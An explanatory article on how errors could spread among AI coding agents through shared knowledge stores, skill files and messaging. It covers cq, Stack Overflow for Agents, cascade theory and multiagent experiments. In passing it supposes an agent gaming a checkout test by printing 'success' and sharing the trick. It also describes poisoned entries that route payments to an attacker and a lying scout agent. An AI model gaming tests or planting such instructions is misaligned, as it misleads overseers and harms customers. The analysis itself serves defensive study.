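# Can AI agents that copy one another's unreviewed solutions spread errors faster than people can respond?

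## How does one agent's solution reach others without human review?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a web browser or a code repository. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails. As it works, it finds facts that were not in its training data, such as the unexpected format in which a payment service reports errors, or a function that is missing from one version of a library but present in the next. Most agents lose these findings when the session ends. In 2026 several organisations released systems that let agents record their findings for other agents to use, sometimes before any person has checked them. Wrong findings can spread this way too, and it is an open question whether they can spread faster than people can notice and retract them.

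A *deployment* is one running installation of an agent, with its own user, data and permissions, so a thousand developers running the same product have a thousand deployments. A *solution* is anything reusable that an agent has found to work, such as a fix, a command, a method, a file of instructions, or an assumption about how someone will judge the task. It is *unreviewed* if no person has checked it before other agents can use it. *Adoption* means acting on a solution taken from another agent, not just retrieving it. *Propagation* is repeated adoption that spreads a solution from one deployment to others. An *error* is a solution that fails or does harm where an agent reuses it, even if it was right where the first agent found it.

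### A fix that charges the customer twice

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop's checkout, which keeps failing an automated test. The test simulates a payment provider that does not respond in time. The agent adds a loop that resends the payment request after a timeout. The simulated provider answers the second request, the test passes, and the agent shares its solution of retrying payment requests that time out.

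That note is accurate about the test. But a timeout means only that the shop received no answer. A real provider may have taken the money and then lost the connection before it could confirm, in which case the second request would charge the customer again.

The standard way to make a payment retry safe is for the shop to attach a unique identifier, known as an idempotency key, to each payment. The provider can then recognise a repeat and return the first result instead of charging again. Requests that only read data, such as a request for an exchange rate, are safe to retry without a key. So whether the shared fix is an error depends on whether the request has a key or only reads data, and neither the test nor the note covers this.

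The example is invented, but real documentation contains similar advice. Mozilla.ai, the Mozilla group's AI company, makes cq, a system for sharing knowledge between coding agents. *CLI*, the guide to cq's command-line tool, shows developers how to submit an entry. Its sample entry has the summary "Use retries for flaky APIs" and the recommended action "Wrap HTTP calls in a retry loop." (An API is the interface through which one program makes requests of another, and HTTP is the protocol that carries most such requests.) The entry is only meant to illustrate the command, and its advice is decent for many calls, but it makes no exception for calls that move money.

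### Why developers want agents to share

The makers of these systems want to stop agents from repeating one another's work. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, the draft proposal for cq, writes that "Every AI agent on earth independently rediscovers the same failures". Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, calls this problem the "Ephemeral Intelligence Gap" in the announcement of its own service for agents. In its example, an agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes working around a changed API, although an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier.

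Language models acquired much of their programming knowledge from people who answered one another's questions in public, and those people have largely stopped. According to Mozilla.ai's launch post *cq* (2026), Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 questions a month in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025. If people no longer write down the problems they find in new software, the agents that run into those problems are an obvious replacement source. Andrew Ng similarly argues in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* that an agent that tries out documentation and finds a bug in it could report the bug for people, and perhaps one day other agents, to correct.

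Sharing solutions almost certainly saves effort, since reading a correct note takes less work than rediscovering its contents, but how much it saves is less clear. In Wilson's worked scenario, one retrieved entry saves an agent about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use) and four minutes, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. But an agent with a ready answer skips the trial and error that might have shown that the answer was wrong.

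### The channels

Shared knowledge stores such as cq are the most deliberate way for solutions to spread between agents. Each entry is a short piece of advice, usually a few sentences with some tags. An agent searches the store before it starts a task or after it hits an error, then works the result into its plan. A person can check an entry before it becomes visible if the store's operator has built in a review step.

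Skill files direct an agent more strongly than store entries do. A skill file is a text file of instructions for one kind of task, in a format that Anthropic originated and many vendors now support. The agent loads it when the task matches the file's description. *cq*, a review of the project's source code in the Commonplace knowledge base, describes a database entry as advice that an agent may consider, and an installed skill file as instructions for how the agent should act, including when it should search and what it should share. If the payment fix moved from the store into a skill file on payment integration, it would become a standing rule instead of one suggestion among several.

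Skill files also spread widely. By Wilson's count in March 2026, more than 30 agent platforms supported the format, and a file written for one ran unchanged on the others. The public registry skills.sh, which the software company Vercel opened in January 2026, listed over 200 skills, and the most popular had more than 26,000 installs. Websites can publish skills too. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention in which a site places an index at a fixed address, where any agent can find each skill's name, description, location and digest. The digest is a fingerprint that lets an agent confirm it downloaded the file the publisher listed, but not that the file's instructions are right. A person would most naturally check a skill when installing it, which usually takes a single command. After that, the skill activates by itself whenever the context fits.

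Persistent memory consists of the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. The agent copies from its own earlier work when it loads or searches these notes in a new session, and a person sees the notes only by opening them. In its basic form, this channel does not cross between deployments, so a bad note in one developer's memory harms only that developer. But memory can feed the other channels. For example, when cq starts up with a shared server configured, it automatically sends the entries stored on the machine to that server, where they wait for approval.

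Many software projects keep instructions for agents in the same repository as the code, often in a file named AGENTS.md. Every agent that opens the project may read them, so a lesson that one contributor's agent writes there can reach all the other contributors' agents. Projects commonly require someone to approve a pull request (a proposed set of changes) before it takes effect. The *Skill Improvement Mandate*, a rule for contributors at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), uses this check by requiring them to put a new lesson in the same pull request as the work that produced it, so that a reviewer sees both. The foundation's own sample unintentionally shows a weakness in this arrangement. A contributor working with Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, adds a blog post and changes the instructions for reviewing pull requests in the same commit, so a reviewer who came to read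 the blog post is also approving a change to how later reviews are done.

The last channel is direct messaging. One agent sends its result to another working on the same job, or posts it where other agents can read it, as on Moltbook, a social network for agents that Ng compares to Reddit. The message enters the receiving agent's context, the text on which the model bases its next step. That alone can lead the agent to reuse the result, without searching for or installing anything. Unless the system's designers route messages through a person, people can check them only afterwards, by reading the log.

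### One entry's path through cq

cq is the best documented of the knowledge stores, and the payment fix can be followed through it step by step. A developer installs it into a coding agent with one command. The installation adds a skill file and a small server on the developer's own machine, which offers the agent five tools: query, propose, confirm, flag and status. According to *Architecture*, Mozilla.ai's technical description, no cq code runs inside the agent itself. Everything the agent does with the store, it does because the skill file contains instructions to do so.

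The agent gets the task of fixing the checkout. Following the skill file, it first queries the store with tags such as "api" and "payments". The server searches the local database and then any shared one, and ranks the results by relevance multiplied by confidence, a number attached to each entry. Relevance depends mostly on how many tags the query and the entry share, with some credit for a matching programming language or framework. This first search returns nothing.

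After the agent solves the problem with the retry loop, it calls the propose tool. This creates a *knowledge unit*, which contains a one-line summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action and tags, and starts with a confidence of 0.5. The developer need not be involved. According to *Introduction*, the opening page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, users typically do not propose units by hand.

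If the developer has not connected a shared server, the unit stays on the machine, where later sessions can use it immediately without review. If there is a shared server, the tool sends the unit there labeled "private", meaning that it belongs to the group using that server. It does not reach the group's agents yet. The Commonplace reviewer found that every new unit enters the server's database as pending, and that ordinary queries return only approved units. A person accepts or rejects each unit in a browser dashboard.

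This review is a real check in the right place, between one person's machine and everyone else's, but it's unclear how much it catches. The reviewer reads a summary, an explanation and an action. The unit contains no link to the session that produced it and no extract from the failing test. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can give an entry legitimacy by judging that it looks correct and safe, but can't verify the observation behind it, because "No reviewer can reproduce the agent's runtime conditions." A reviewer who has worked with payments would probably stop the retry entry, but one who hasn't might take it for routine good practice.

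Once people have approved the entry, agents vote on it. They can confirm it if they used it successfully, or flag it if they found it wrong or stale. In the code that the Commonplace reviewer read, each confirmation adds 0.1 to the entry's confidence and each flag subtracts 0.15. Four confirmations raise the payment fix from 0.5 to 0.9, and it then takes three flags to bring it back below 0.5. At equal relevance, an entry at 0.9 scores 1.8 times as high in the ranking as a new one at 0.5. Agents that try the retry against a test will have reason to confirm it within minutes, but they won't have reason to flag it until a customer reads a bank statement and sees the problem.

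The final step, from private to public use, is still mostly a proposal. In Wilson's design, an organisation nominates an entry for a public commons, an agent removes details specific to the organisation, and human reviewers accept the result, merge it with similar nominations or reject it. An individual developer could nominate an entry directly and would face a lighter review. The nominating organisation's own copy stays in use whatever the public reviewers decide, so rejecting a faulty entry protects other users but not the organisation itself, unless someone acts on the reason given. Removing details can also remove the condition that made a solution right. In one of Wilson's illustrations, a team finds that a particular internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds where its documentation gives 5. In the public version, this finding about one service becomes advice that any internal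 service running batch operations may need three times the documented timeout. The payment fix could lose the words "in the test environment" in the same way.

Wilson also gives an example similar to the payment case. Three organisations report that the payment company Stripe sends the same notification more than once, and a reviewer merges their reports into a general rule to store each event's identifier and reject duplicates. This is a sound answer to a problem closely related to the double charge, except that the duplicates are received rather than sent. The same store could hold both this rule and the faulty retry, but an agent searching for help with a timeout would have no particular reason to retrieve the rule about duplicates.

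The table separates the working parts of cq from the planned ones.

| Part of cq | State | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Local store with query, propose, confirm and flag | Working, in a version 0.x that may still change | *Introduction* |
| Human approval before entries on a shared server become searchable | Working | *Introduction*; the Commonplace review |
| Public commons, for reading | Working; Mozilla.ai supplies the entries | *Introduction* |
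| Public commons, for nominations from outside | Planned | *Introduction* |
| Organisation accounts on the hosted service | Planned; a team can run its own server meanwhile | *Introduction* |
| Automatic screening of entries; verified identity of contributors | In the design, but missing from the propose and query code in spring 2026 | the Commonplace review |

Mozilla.ai announced the hosted service in the post *cq exchange*. Each user gets a private namespace and accepts or rejects what their own agents propose. Wilson's proposal forbids self-review for entries that move to a wider audience. That rule matters little while only the owner can read the namespace, but it will matter once the public route opens.

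For now, cq lets an unreviewed solution pass between sessions on one machine and an approved one pass between people who share a server. It does not pass solutions between strangers, except those Mozilla.ai itself publishes. The skills.sh listing for *cq* (2026) showed 12 installs, so use through that route looks modest, though developers can install it in several other ways. Whether human review can keep up with millions of contributions is untested, and Wilson lists it as an open question.

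### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow opened its service as a public beta on 10 June 2026, whereas cq is not yet public in the same way. Agents search the service before attempting a task. When they find nothing and then solve the problem themselves, they draft one of three types of post. A Question sets out an unsolved problem, a TIL ("today I learned") records one debugging episode with its cause and fix, and a Blueprint describes a reusable design. According to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, an interview about the service, agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers, so much of the traffic is ready-made advice. Stack Overflow sets its highest quality bar for Blueprints because "one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent building that kind of thing".

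Accounts differ on what human check a post gets before publication. Stack Overflow's announcement says the service's skill file instructs the agent to show each draft to its user before publishing. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes a stricter process, in which publication requires review and approval and agents have no direct write access. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) adds a multi-agent screen that checks the code before a submission reaches a human moderator. Stack Overflow also uses the phrase "multi-agent verification loop", but the verification it describes happens after publication, when agents and developers who tried a post report what worked and what they had to change.

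According to its announcement, Stack Overflow relies on an instruction in a skill file, which works as long as the agent follows it and the user reads the draft with some care. cq's server doesn't show a post until someone approves it, so it blocks unapproved posts even if the agent or the user is careless. Stack Overflow may well enforce approval on its servers too, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Even when the check happens, the reviewer is the user whose agent wrote the post, and that user has just watched the test pass and wants to move on.

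Stack Overflow relies on accountability instead of an independent reviewer. A developer must claim each agent through an existing Stack Overflow account, and the agent's record counts towards that developer's reputation. This could discourage careless posting, since people on the site care about their scores. But a developer's reputation suffers only if someone discovers that a post was wrong. The payment fix would be posted as a TIL under a real developer's name, and other agents whose tests passed would report favourably on it.

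The service appears to be growing. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that users created agents on it at up to ten times the earlier rate, helped by a plugin for ChatGPT. That multiple does not show how many agents there are or how often they act on what they find.

### Honest errors, gamed tests and planted instructions

Wrong solutions enter these channels in different ways, and a check that catches one kind may miss another. The payment retry is an honest error, because the agent solved its immediate problem and accurately reported what it did.

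Suppose instead the agent finds that the checkout test only looks for the word "success" in a log file, so it writes code that prints the word and sends no payment. It then tells other agents that printing "success" makes the test pass. That claim is true, and any agent facing the same test can reproduce it, so even many confirmations from other agents wouldn't show that the checkout works. To catch the shortcut, someone has to ask what the test was meant to check.

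A planted instruction is different because a person intends the harm. An attacker might publish a timeout "fix" that routes card payments through a server the attacker controls. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included "Memory and Context Poisoning" in its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agent applications. Tech Times reports that Stack Overflow designed its screening with that entry in mind. The motive can also be commercial. Wilson worries about firms that pay to fill a commons with advice to use their products.

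Most of the automatic screening in cq's design targets this last kind. The plan is to scan each proposal for personal data, hidden commands to the model, vendor bias and general quality. A planted instruction may well trigger one of those filters, but nothing in the retry entry should trigger them. It is short, polite, relevant and free of secrets, and it would look the same if it were correct.

### Copying and common cause

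An error has a *common cause* when many agents make it independently because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. For example, an investigator might find the double-charging retry in a hundred deployments even though it never spread between them. If all hundred agents run on the same model, or worked from the same misleading documentation, each may have written the loop without any contact with the others.

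The makers' argument for sharing is that agents run into the same problems for the same reasons. Wilson writes that agents everywhere hit the same faults in isolation, which means they fail alike without copying one another. Some of this similarity comes from the outside world, since Stripe's API behaves identically for everyone, and some comes from the models. A shared store is meant to let one agent's discovery spare the rest, but agents can also end up with the same mistake by copying it from the store.

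Copying and a common cause call for different responses. Deleting the entry from the store prevents further copying, but it doesn't stop agents that would produce the same loop from scratch. To stop those, someone has to change the model, the prompt or the documentation. The number of affected deployments also grows differently. With copying, deployments that have already adopted the loop can lead others to adopt it later, while a common cause can affect deployments everywhere on the day a vendor releases a new model.

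A log showing that an agent retrieved the entry before it wrote the code is the most direct evidence that it copied the error rather than making it independently. Arbitrary details also help. If fifty deployments all retry exactly four times with a pause of 1.7 seconds, they probably have a common written source, because independent authors would have chosen different numbers. The strongest test compares deployments whose agents have access to a shared store with deployments whose agents don't. In an invented example, 30 of 100 deployments write the faulty retry without access, and 45 of 100 write it with access. Copying then accounts for the 15 additional cases. Some of the other 30 may have copied the entry too, but they would have made the mistake anyway.

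Confirmations in a knowledge store blur the distinction between working out a fix and copying it. Wilson wants a unit confirmed by three agents from three independent organisations to count for more than one with 800 confirmations from two organisations. That is sensible, but organisations that use the same model are less independent than they look, because a model inclined to write the bare retry is presumably also inclined to approve of it. Mozilla.ai's design, as described in *Architecture*, partly allows for this by recording the model family behind each confirmation and showing the breakdown to any agent that retrieves the unit. The Commonplace reviewer, who read the code in spring 2026, found that the confidence score was still simple arithmetic and listed diversity of model families among the things it might later include. The breakdown also would not show whether the confirming agents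 had worked out the fix themselves or had read it in the store first. For the payment entry, 20 confirmations could come from 20 agents that each worked out the retry unaided, or from one that did and 19 that accepted its answer.

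## Why would agents adopt a wrong solution from one another?

The 19 agents that accepted another agent's payment retry were not necessarily careless. The retry had passed a test and other agents had adopted it, which are usually good reasons to trust a solution. But both can mislead an agent in ways it has little chance of noticing on its own.

### Selection by visible success

An agent normally shares a solution after some sign that it works, which for a coding agent is usually a passing test. This filters out faults that the test detects, but agents still share wrong solutions that pass the test, along with the correct ones.

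Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 agents separately repair the shop's checkout. Sixty resend the payment with an idempotency key, 20 resend it without one, and 20 write code that crashes. The test stops the 20 crashes, so the agents share 80 solutions, of which 20 can charge a customer twice. The test has cut the faulty fraction from 40% to 25%, but it can't detect the faults that remain. An agent that takes one of the 80 solutions and reruns the test will see it pass whether or not the solution is correct. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, a result that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however many times the agent repeats the test.

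The bare retry also takes less code than the version with a key, so an agent that writes it may well finish first. If that agent shares its code, later agents that search for existing solutions before they start may never write the safe version.

A store that ranks solutions by how often they pass can even favour a wrong solution over the right one. Code that merely prints "success" for the test to find will pass every time, while a genuine fix might fail one run in ten because the simulated provider is slow.

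### Information cascades

All of this can happen even if agents ignore how many others have adopted a solution. When they do consider one another's choices, a further problem arises, called an *information cascade*. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described it in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to explain why people so often converge on the same behaviour, and why the behaviour is so often a mistake. In a cascade, it is best for a person to follow those who went before, whatever that person's own information suggests. In one of their examples, a journal referee who hears that two other journals have rejected a paper has grounds to doubt it before reading it. A third rejection would then influence a referee at a fourth journal.

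The payment retry can illustrate the model. Agents decide one after another whether to adopt the retry, which is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Each agent checks it privately, perhaps by reading the provider's documentation, and gets the correct verdict 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' checks. An agent sees what earlier agents chose but not what their checks found. If the evidence for and against is equal, the agent goes by its own check.

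Suppose the first agent adopts the retry. It had only its own check to go on, so the second agent can infer that the check was favourable. If the second agent's own check is also favourable, it adopts the retry too. If not, the two checks balance out, and the second agent follows its own and rejects the retry. Either way, other agents can infer the result of its check from its choice.

Now suppose that both have adopted, and that a third agent's check is unfavourable. Each favourable check multiplies the odds that the retry is right by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), so two of them raise the odds from even to 49 to 9. The third agent's unfavourable check divides the odds by 7/3, which leaves them at 7 to 3 in favour, so the agent adopts a solution in which its own check found a fault. It would also have adopted after a favourable check, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent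 and every agent after it therefore face the same decision as the third.

A cascade therefore starts once one choice leads the other by two. The chance that the first two checks are both correct is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases, the two checks cancel out and the next pair of agents starts over. When a cascade starts, the chance that it is wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. A cascade starts after two agents 58% of the time, and within ten agents about 99% of the time. Agents who join later add no information, so the chance that the cascade is wrong stays at about 16% however many follow.

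An agent working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so each agent does better by following the others. But the group does far worse than it could if agents published their checks as well as their choices. A late agent could then follow the majority of all the checks so far, and its risk of error would shrink towards zero as the checks accumulated.

| How a late agent decides | Chance that it is wrong |
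|---|---|
| By its own check only | 30% |
| By earlier choices, where agents toss a coin at a tie | 25% |
| By earlier choices, where agents go by their own check at a tie | 16% |
| By the majority of 11 independent checks | 8% |
| By the majority of 21 independent checks | 3% |
| By the majority of 101 independent checks | about 0.001% |

In the 1992 paper, agents break ties with a coin toss. This makes their choices less informative to those who follow, because two adoptions in a row may reflect only one favourable check and a lucky coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, points out that slight overconfidence helps. Someone who trusts their own evidence a little too much never tosses the coin, so everyone after them learns more from their choice.

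Small differences in ability can have the opposite effect. If the first agent's check is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, all the later agents should defer to the first even when their own checks disagree. The whole group then relies on one check and is wrong 29% of the time. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority to guard against this. In a shared store, the same danger arises when an early entry comes from a model that the others have reason to think is slightly better than they are.

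People trying to correct errors could exploit a weakness in cascades. However many agents have joined, the evidence behind a cascade amounts to only two more favourable checks than unfavourable ones. One public report against the retry reduces that lead to one, even if the report is no more reliable than a single agent's check. The next agent whose own check is unfavourable then has evenly balanced evidence and rejects the retry.

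*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews laboratory experiments in which people saw private evidence and one another's announcements. The groups usually failed to make full use of their information, much as cascade theory predicts, but individuals departed from the theory. Some relied on their own evidence when they should have followed others, which helped those who came after them. Others did not realise that announcements made late in a cascade carry no information. In one experiment, evidence strong enough in theory to break a cascade did not always do so.

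### How well the model fits agents

The central assumption, that agents see choices but not the evidence behind them, describes today's knowledge stores fairly well. A unit in cq has no link to the session that produced it, and a confirmation is a vote with no evidence attached. Agents also don't need to know the order in which the others acted. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections is as informative as the full history. A public registry that shows install counts leaves out the agents and people who looked at a skill and declined it, so a large count may look more persuasive than it should. There is some evidence that people respond to such counts. The 2021 survey cites a study of free software on the download site CNET, where downloads dropped steeply as a program's popularity rank worsened.

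Cascades arise because a choice between two options, such as confirming or flagging a fix, hides most of what the chooser knew. If agents could give graded answers, such as a 65% chance that the fix is right, each agent's evidence would shift its report a little, and later agents could infer that evidence from the report.

Independence is the assumption that fits AI agents worst. Agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as discussed earlier, and this limits the benefit of pooling their checks more than it raises the chance of a wrong cascade. Suppose a model has a blind spot on 10% of problems, where every agent's check fails in the same way, while on the other 90% the checks are independent and wrong 22% of the time. Each agent is still wrong on about 30% of all problems. Under the same lead-of-two rule, the chance of a wrong cascade rises only slightly, to about 17%. But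 pooling the checks can no longer bring the error below 10%, even with a million agents.

Language models seem to share many of their errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from an Australian research organisation, cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different vendors. The study used benchmark questions and did not ask models to judge another agent's fix, so the exact figure may not carry over, but the result is a good reason to give less weight to agreement between agents.

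Other differences work in the agents' favour. In the model nobody learns how an adoption turned out, whereas a coding agent runs the code it adopts. If the fault shows within minutes, the adopters can report it and the cascade should stop. The theory is therefore most worrying when the harm appears late or somewhere else, such as a second charge on a customer's bank statement. The theory also assumes a limit to how strong any one agent's evidence can be. Zollman cites a proof that a group eventually settles on the right answer if there is always some chance that a member will receive evidence strong enough to outweigh the choices of any number of predecessors. An agent with access to the provider's record of real charges would have evidence nearly that strong about the retry, but most coding agents work with a simulated provider and never see such records.

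Finally, the agents in the theory apply Bayes' rule perfectly. Language models may follow one another more or less than they should, and only experiments can show which.

### What Anthropic's agents did in groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments that show how alike agents running on the company's Claude models can be. In one, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same moment to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Given the simultaneous start, they probably didn't copy the name from one another. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject matter, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

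A branch name has no right answer, so these coincidences do not show how often agents would misjudge the same fix. Closer evidence comes from another experiment, in which Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by calculating the paths of light) or a compiler that can compile its own source code. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

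In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether an agent can tell that one of its sources is lying. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of several routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, which each reported part of the facts. One scout lied at a set rate, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As Anthropic raised the rate of lying, accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, its mid-sized line, but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. Newer models did better in all four scenarios that Anthropic tried.

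That is encouraging for resisting planted instructions, at least where honest agents have reported on the same point. It helps less with honest errors, because every agent that tried the bare retry against the test can truthfully report that it worked, so there is no contradiction to find. The listener also heard from the same four scouts repeatedly, so it could learn which to distrust, whereas an agent that retrieves one entry from a stranger has no history to judge it by.

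The results were worse when the agents had to listen to a member who knew better. Anthropic tested this with a design from psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all share favor the wrong option, but individual agents hold other facts that should lead the group to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

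After discussion, most groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have given 50%, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option and the private facts did not change the groups' minds. The same could easily happen with the payment retry. Three agents know that the test passes, and a fourth has read that a provider may take the money before the connection drops. If the fourth agent does not mention this, or gives way when the others disagree, the group will adopt the retry.

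Anthropic observes that these two experiments call for opposite corrections. Telling agents to be more sceptical of one another would help the listener with the lying scout, but it would also make a group quicker to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. An agent has to judge which source to trust on which point, and it has little basis for doing so when a store reduces everything to a confidence score.

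Sharing appeared to help agents find security vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the same prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. The group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by agents that worked in isolation, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

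The results don't show that sharing made the agents more than twelve times as productive, because the group also used about four times as many tokens as the isolated agents (27 million against 6.5 million). Anthropic had told the isolated agents to concentrate on the core directories of each project, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of the group's findings lay outside the core. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in vulnerabilities found per token. The two lists of vulnerabilities were largely different, with only 12 in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the isolated agents found.

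The group did gain the freedom to search where the faults were. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of fault. Mistakes were also less harmful in this task, because one agent's mistake did not undermine another's work and the arbiter examined every finding separately. An agent that builds a checkout on another agent's retry code has neither protection.

Agents do not always use one another's work, even when they can. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Agents on two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by staying in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files a good deal and had a high rate of accepted changes. An error in a file that no other agent touches has fewer chances to spread, though it can still harm users of the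 finished game.

### Following the majority

In the hidden-profile groups, agents exchanged arguments as well as votes. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed agents only the votes. They simulated groups of 50 agents, with every agent in a group running the same model. They tested nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" against "nationalism" and cats against dogs. At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of which opinion every other agent supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not include its own previous opinion.

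Nearly all the responses followed one curve. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone supports the second option to +1 when everyone supports the first. The probability that an agent picks the first option is

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The number *h* measures the model's own leaning towards the first option, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

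Suppose, for illustration, that β = 2 and *h* = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks its preferred option 69% of the time. If 95% of the others support the opposite option, it picks its preferred one only 6% of the time. A group that starts with such a majority keeps it, with about 94% of its members supporting an option that most of them would have turned down in an evenly divided group. De Marzo and colleagues derive the exact conditions for this from the physics of magnets, where the same equation describes how neighbouring atoms line up. A majority for the option the model disfavours can persist only if β is greater than 1 and *h* is small enough, which for β = 2 means below about 0.27.

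For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers predicted that a majority opposed to the model's leaning could persist on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for the version of Gemini in the study and about 30% for the version of ChatGPT. The researchers checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

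They also added agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 such agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 of them produced no lasting change. For some pairs of opinions, adding a number of agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough.

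These percentages may not match the rates at which agents would adopt bad code, for several reasons. The pairs were opinions, and "wrong" meant only contrary to the model's own leaning. The agents knew only what the others supported and had no earlier view of their own to defend. An agent that can open the documentation or run a test has more evidence to weigh against a majority. The researchers also used small versions of the commercial models and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Still, the study shows that a model's answer when asked alone can be a poor guide to its answer when it sees a large majority. A developer who tests one agent on the payment retry and sees it refuse has learned little about what it would do after seeing 45 confirmations.

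The subject matter also makes a difference. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents deciding whether to share posts on a simulated social network, found that how far a post travelled depended on both the post and the network. Stronger models may not be less likely to adopt wrong solutions. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, while in Anthropic's experiments the most capable model was the best at resisting both a liar and a mistaken group. Both findings could hold if capable models weigh evidence well when they have some and otherwise treat the majority as the best evidence available, but neither study tested that explanation.

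### Does more sharing correct errors?

Showing agents more of one another's evidence might not stop wrong solutions from spreading. Philosophers of science have studied a similar question using models of researchers who share their full results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found that a group in such a model can be more reliable when its members see fewer of one another's results.

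He begins with an example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Their initial probabilities that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks best to them, so only the last two try the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results, which had a 16% chance of happening. When all four researchers learn of both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favor the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56. She would have kept using the new treatment, and later results could have shown that it was better.

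Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. He compared a ring, in which each member sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which each member sees everyone's results. The ring found the better option more often, but the complete network found it much faster. In a sparse network like the ring, a run of bad luck discourages only a few members, and the others keep collecting evidence.

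This could happen to the safe version of the payment fix. Suppose the first two agents to try idempotency keys test them with a simulated provider that does not recognise them, so the tests fail. If every agent sees both reports immediately, they may all settle on retrying without the keys, and no one will find out that the keys work with the real provider. The other agents will still try the keys if the reports reach only a few.

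Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the effect is real but occurs only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had compared an old option that succeeds 50% of the time with a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, which makes the better one very hard to identify. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations across a much wider range of settings, again with at least 10,000 runs for each. For groups of ten, with each member making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage was larger with fewer trials per round and smaller with bigger groups. With 100 members and the options as close as in Zollman's original, the ring reached the right answer in 100% of runs and the complete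 network in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Less sharing probably wouldn't help with most shared fixes. A popular store has thousands of users, and the difference between a good fix and a bad one is usually much larger than a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit of less sharing would then be far too small to justify waiting a hundred times as long for the right answer. The exceptions are likely to be obscure problems, where a few agents have each tried something once or twice.

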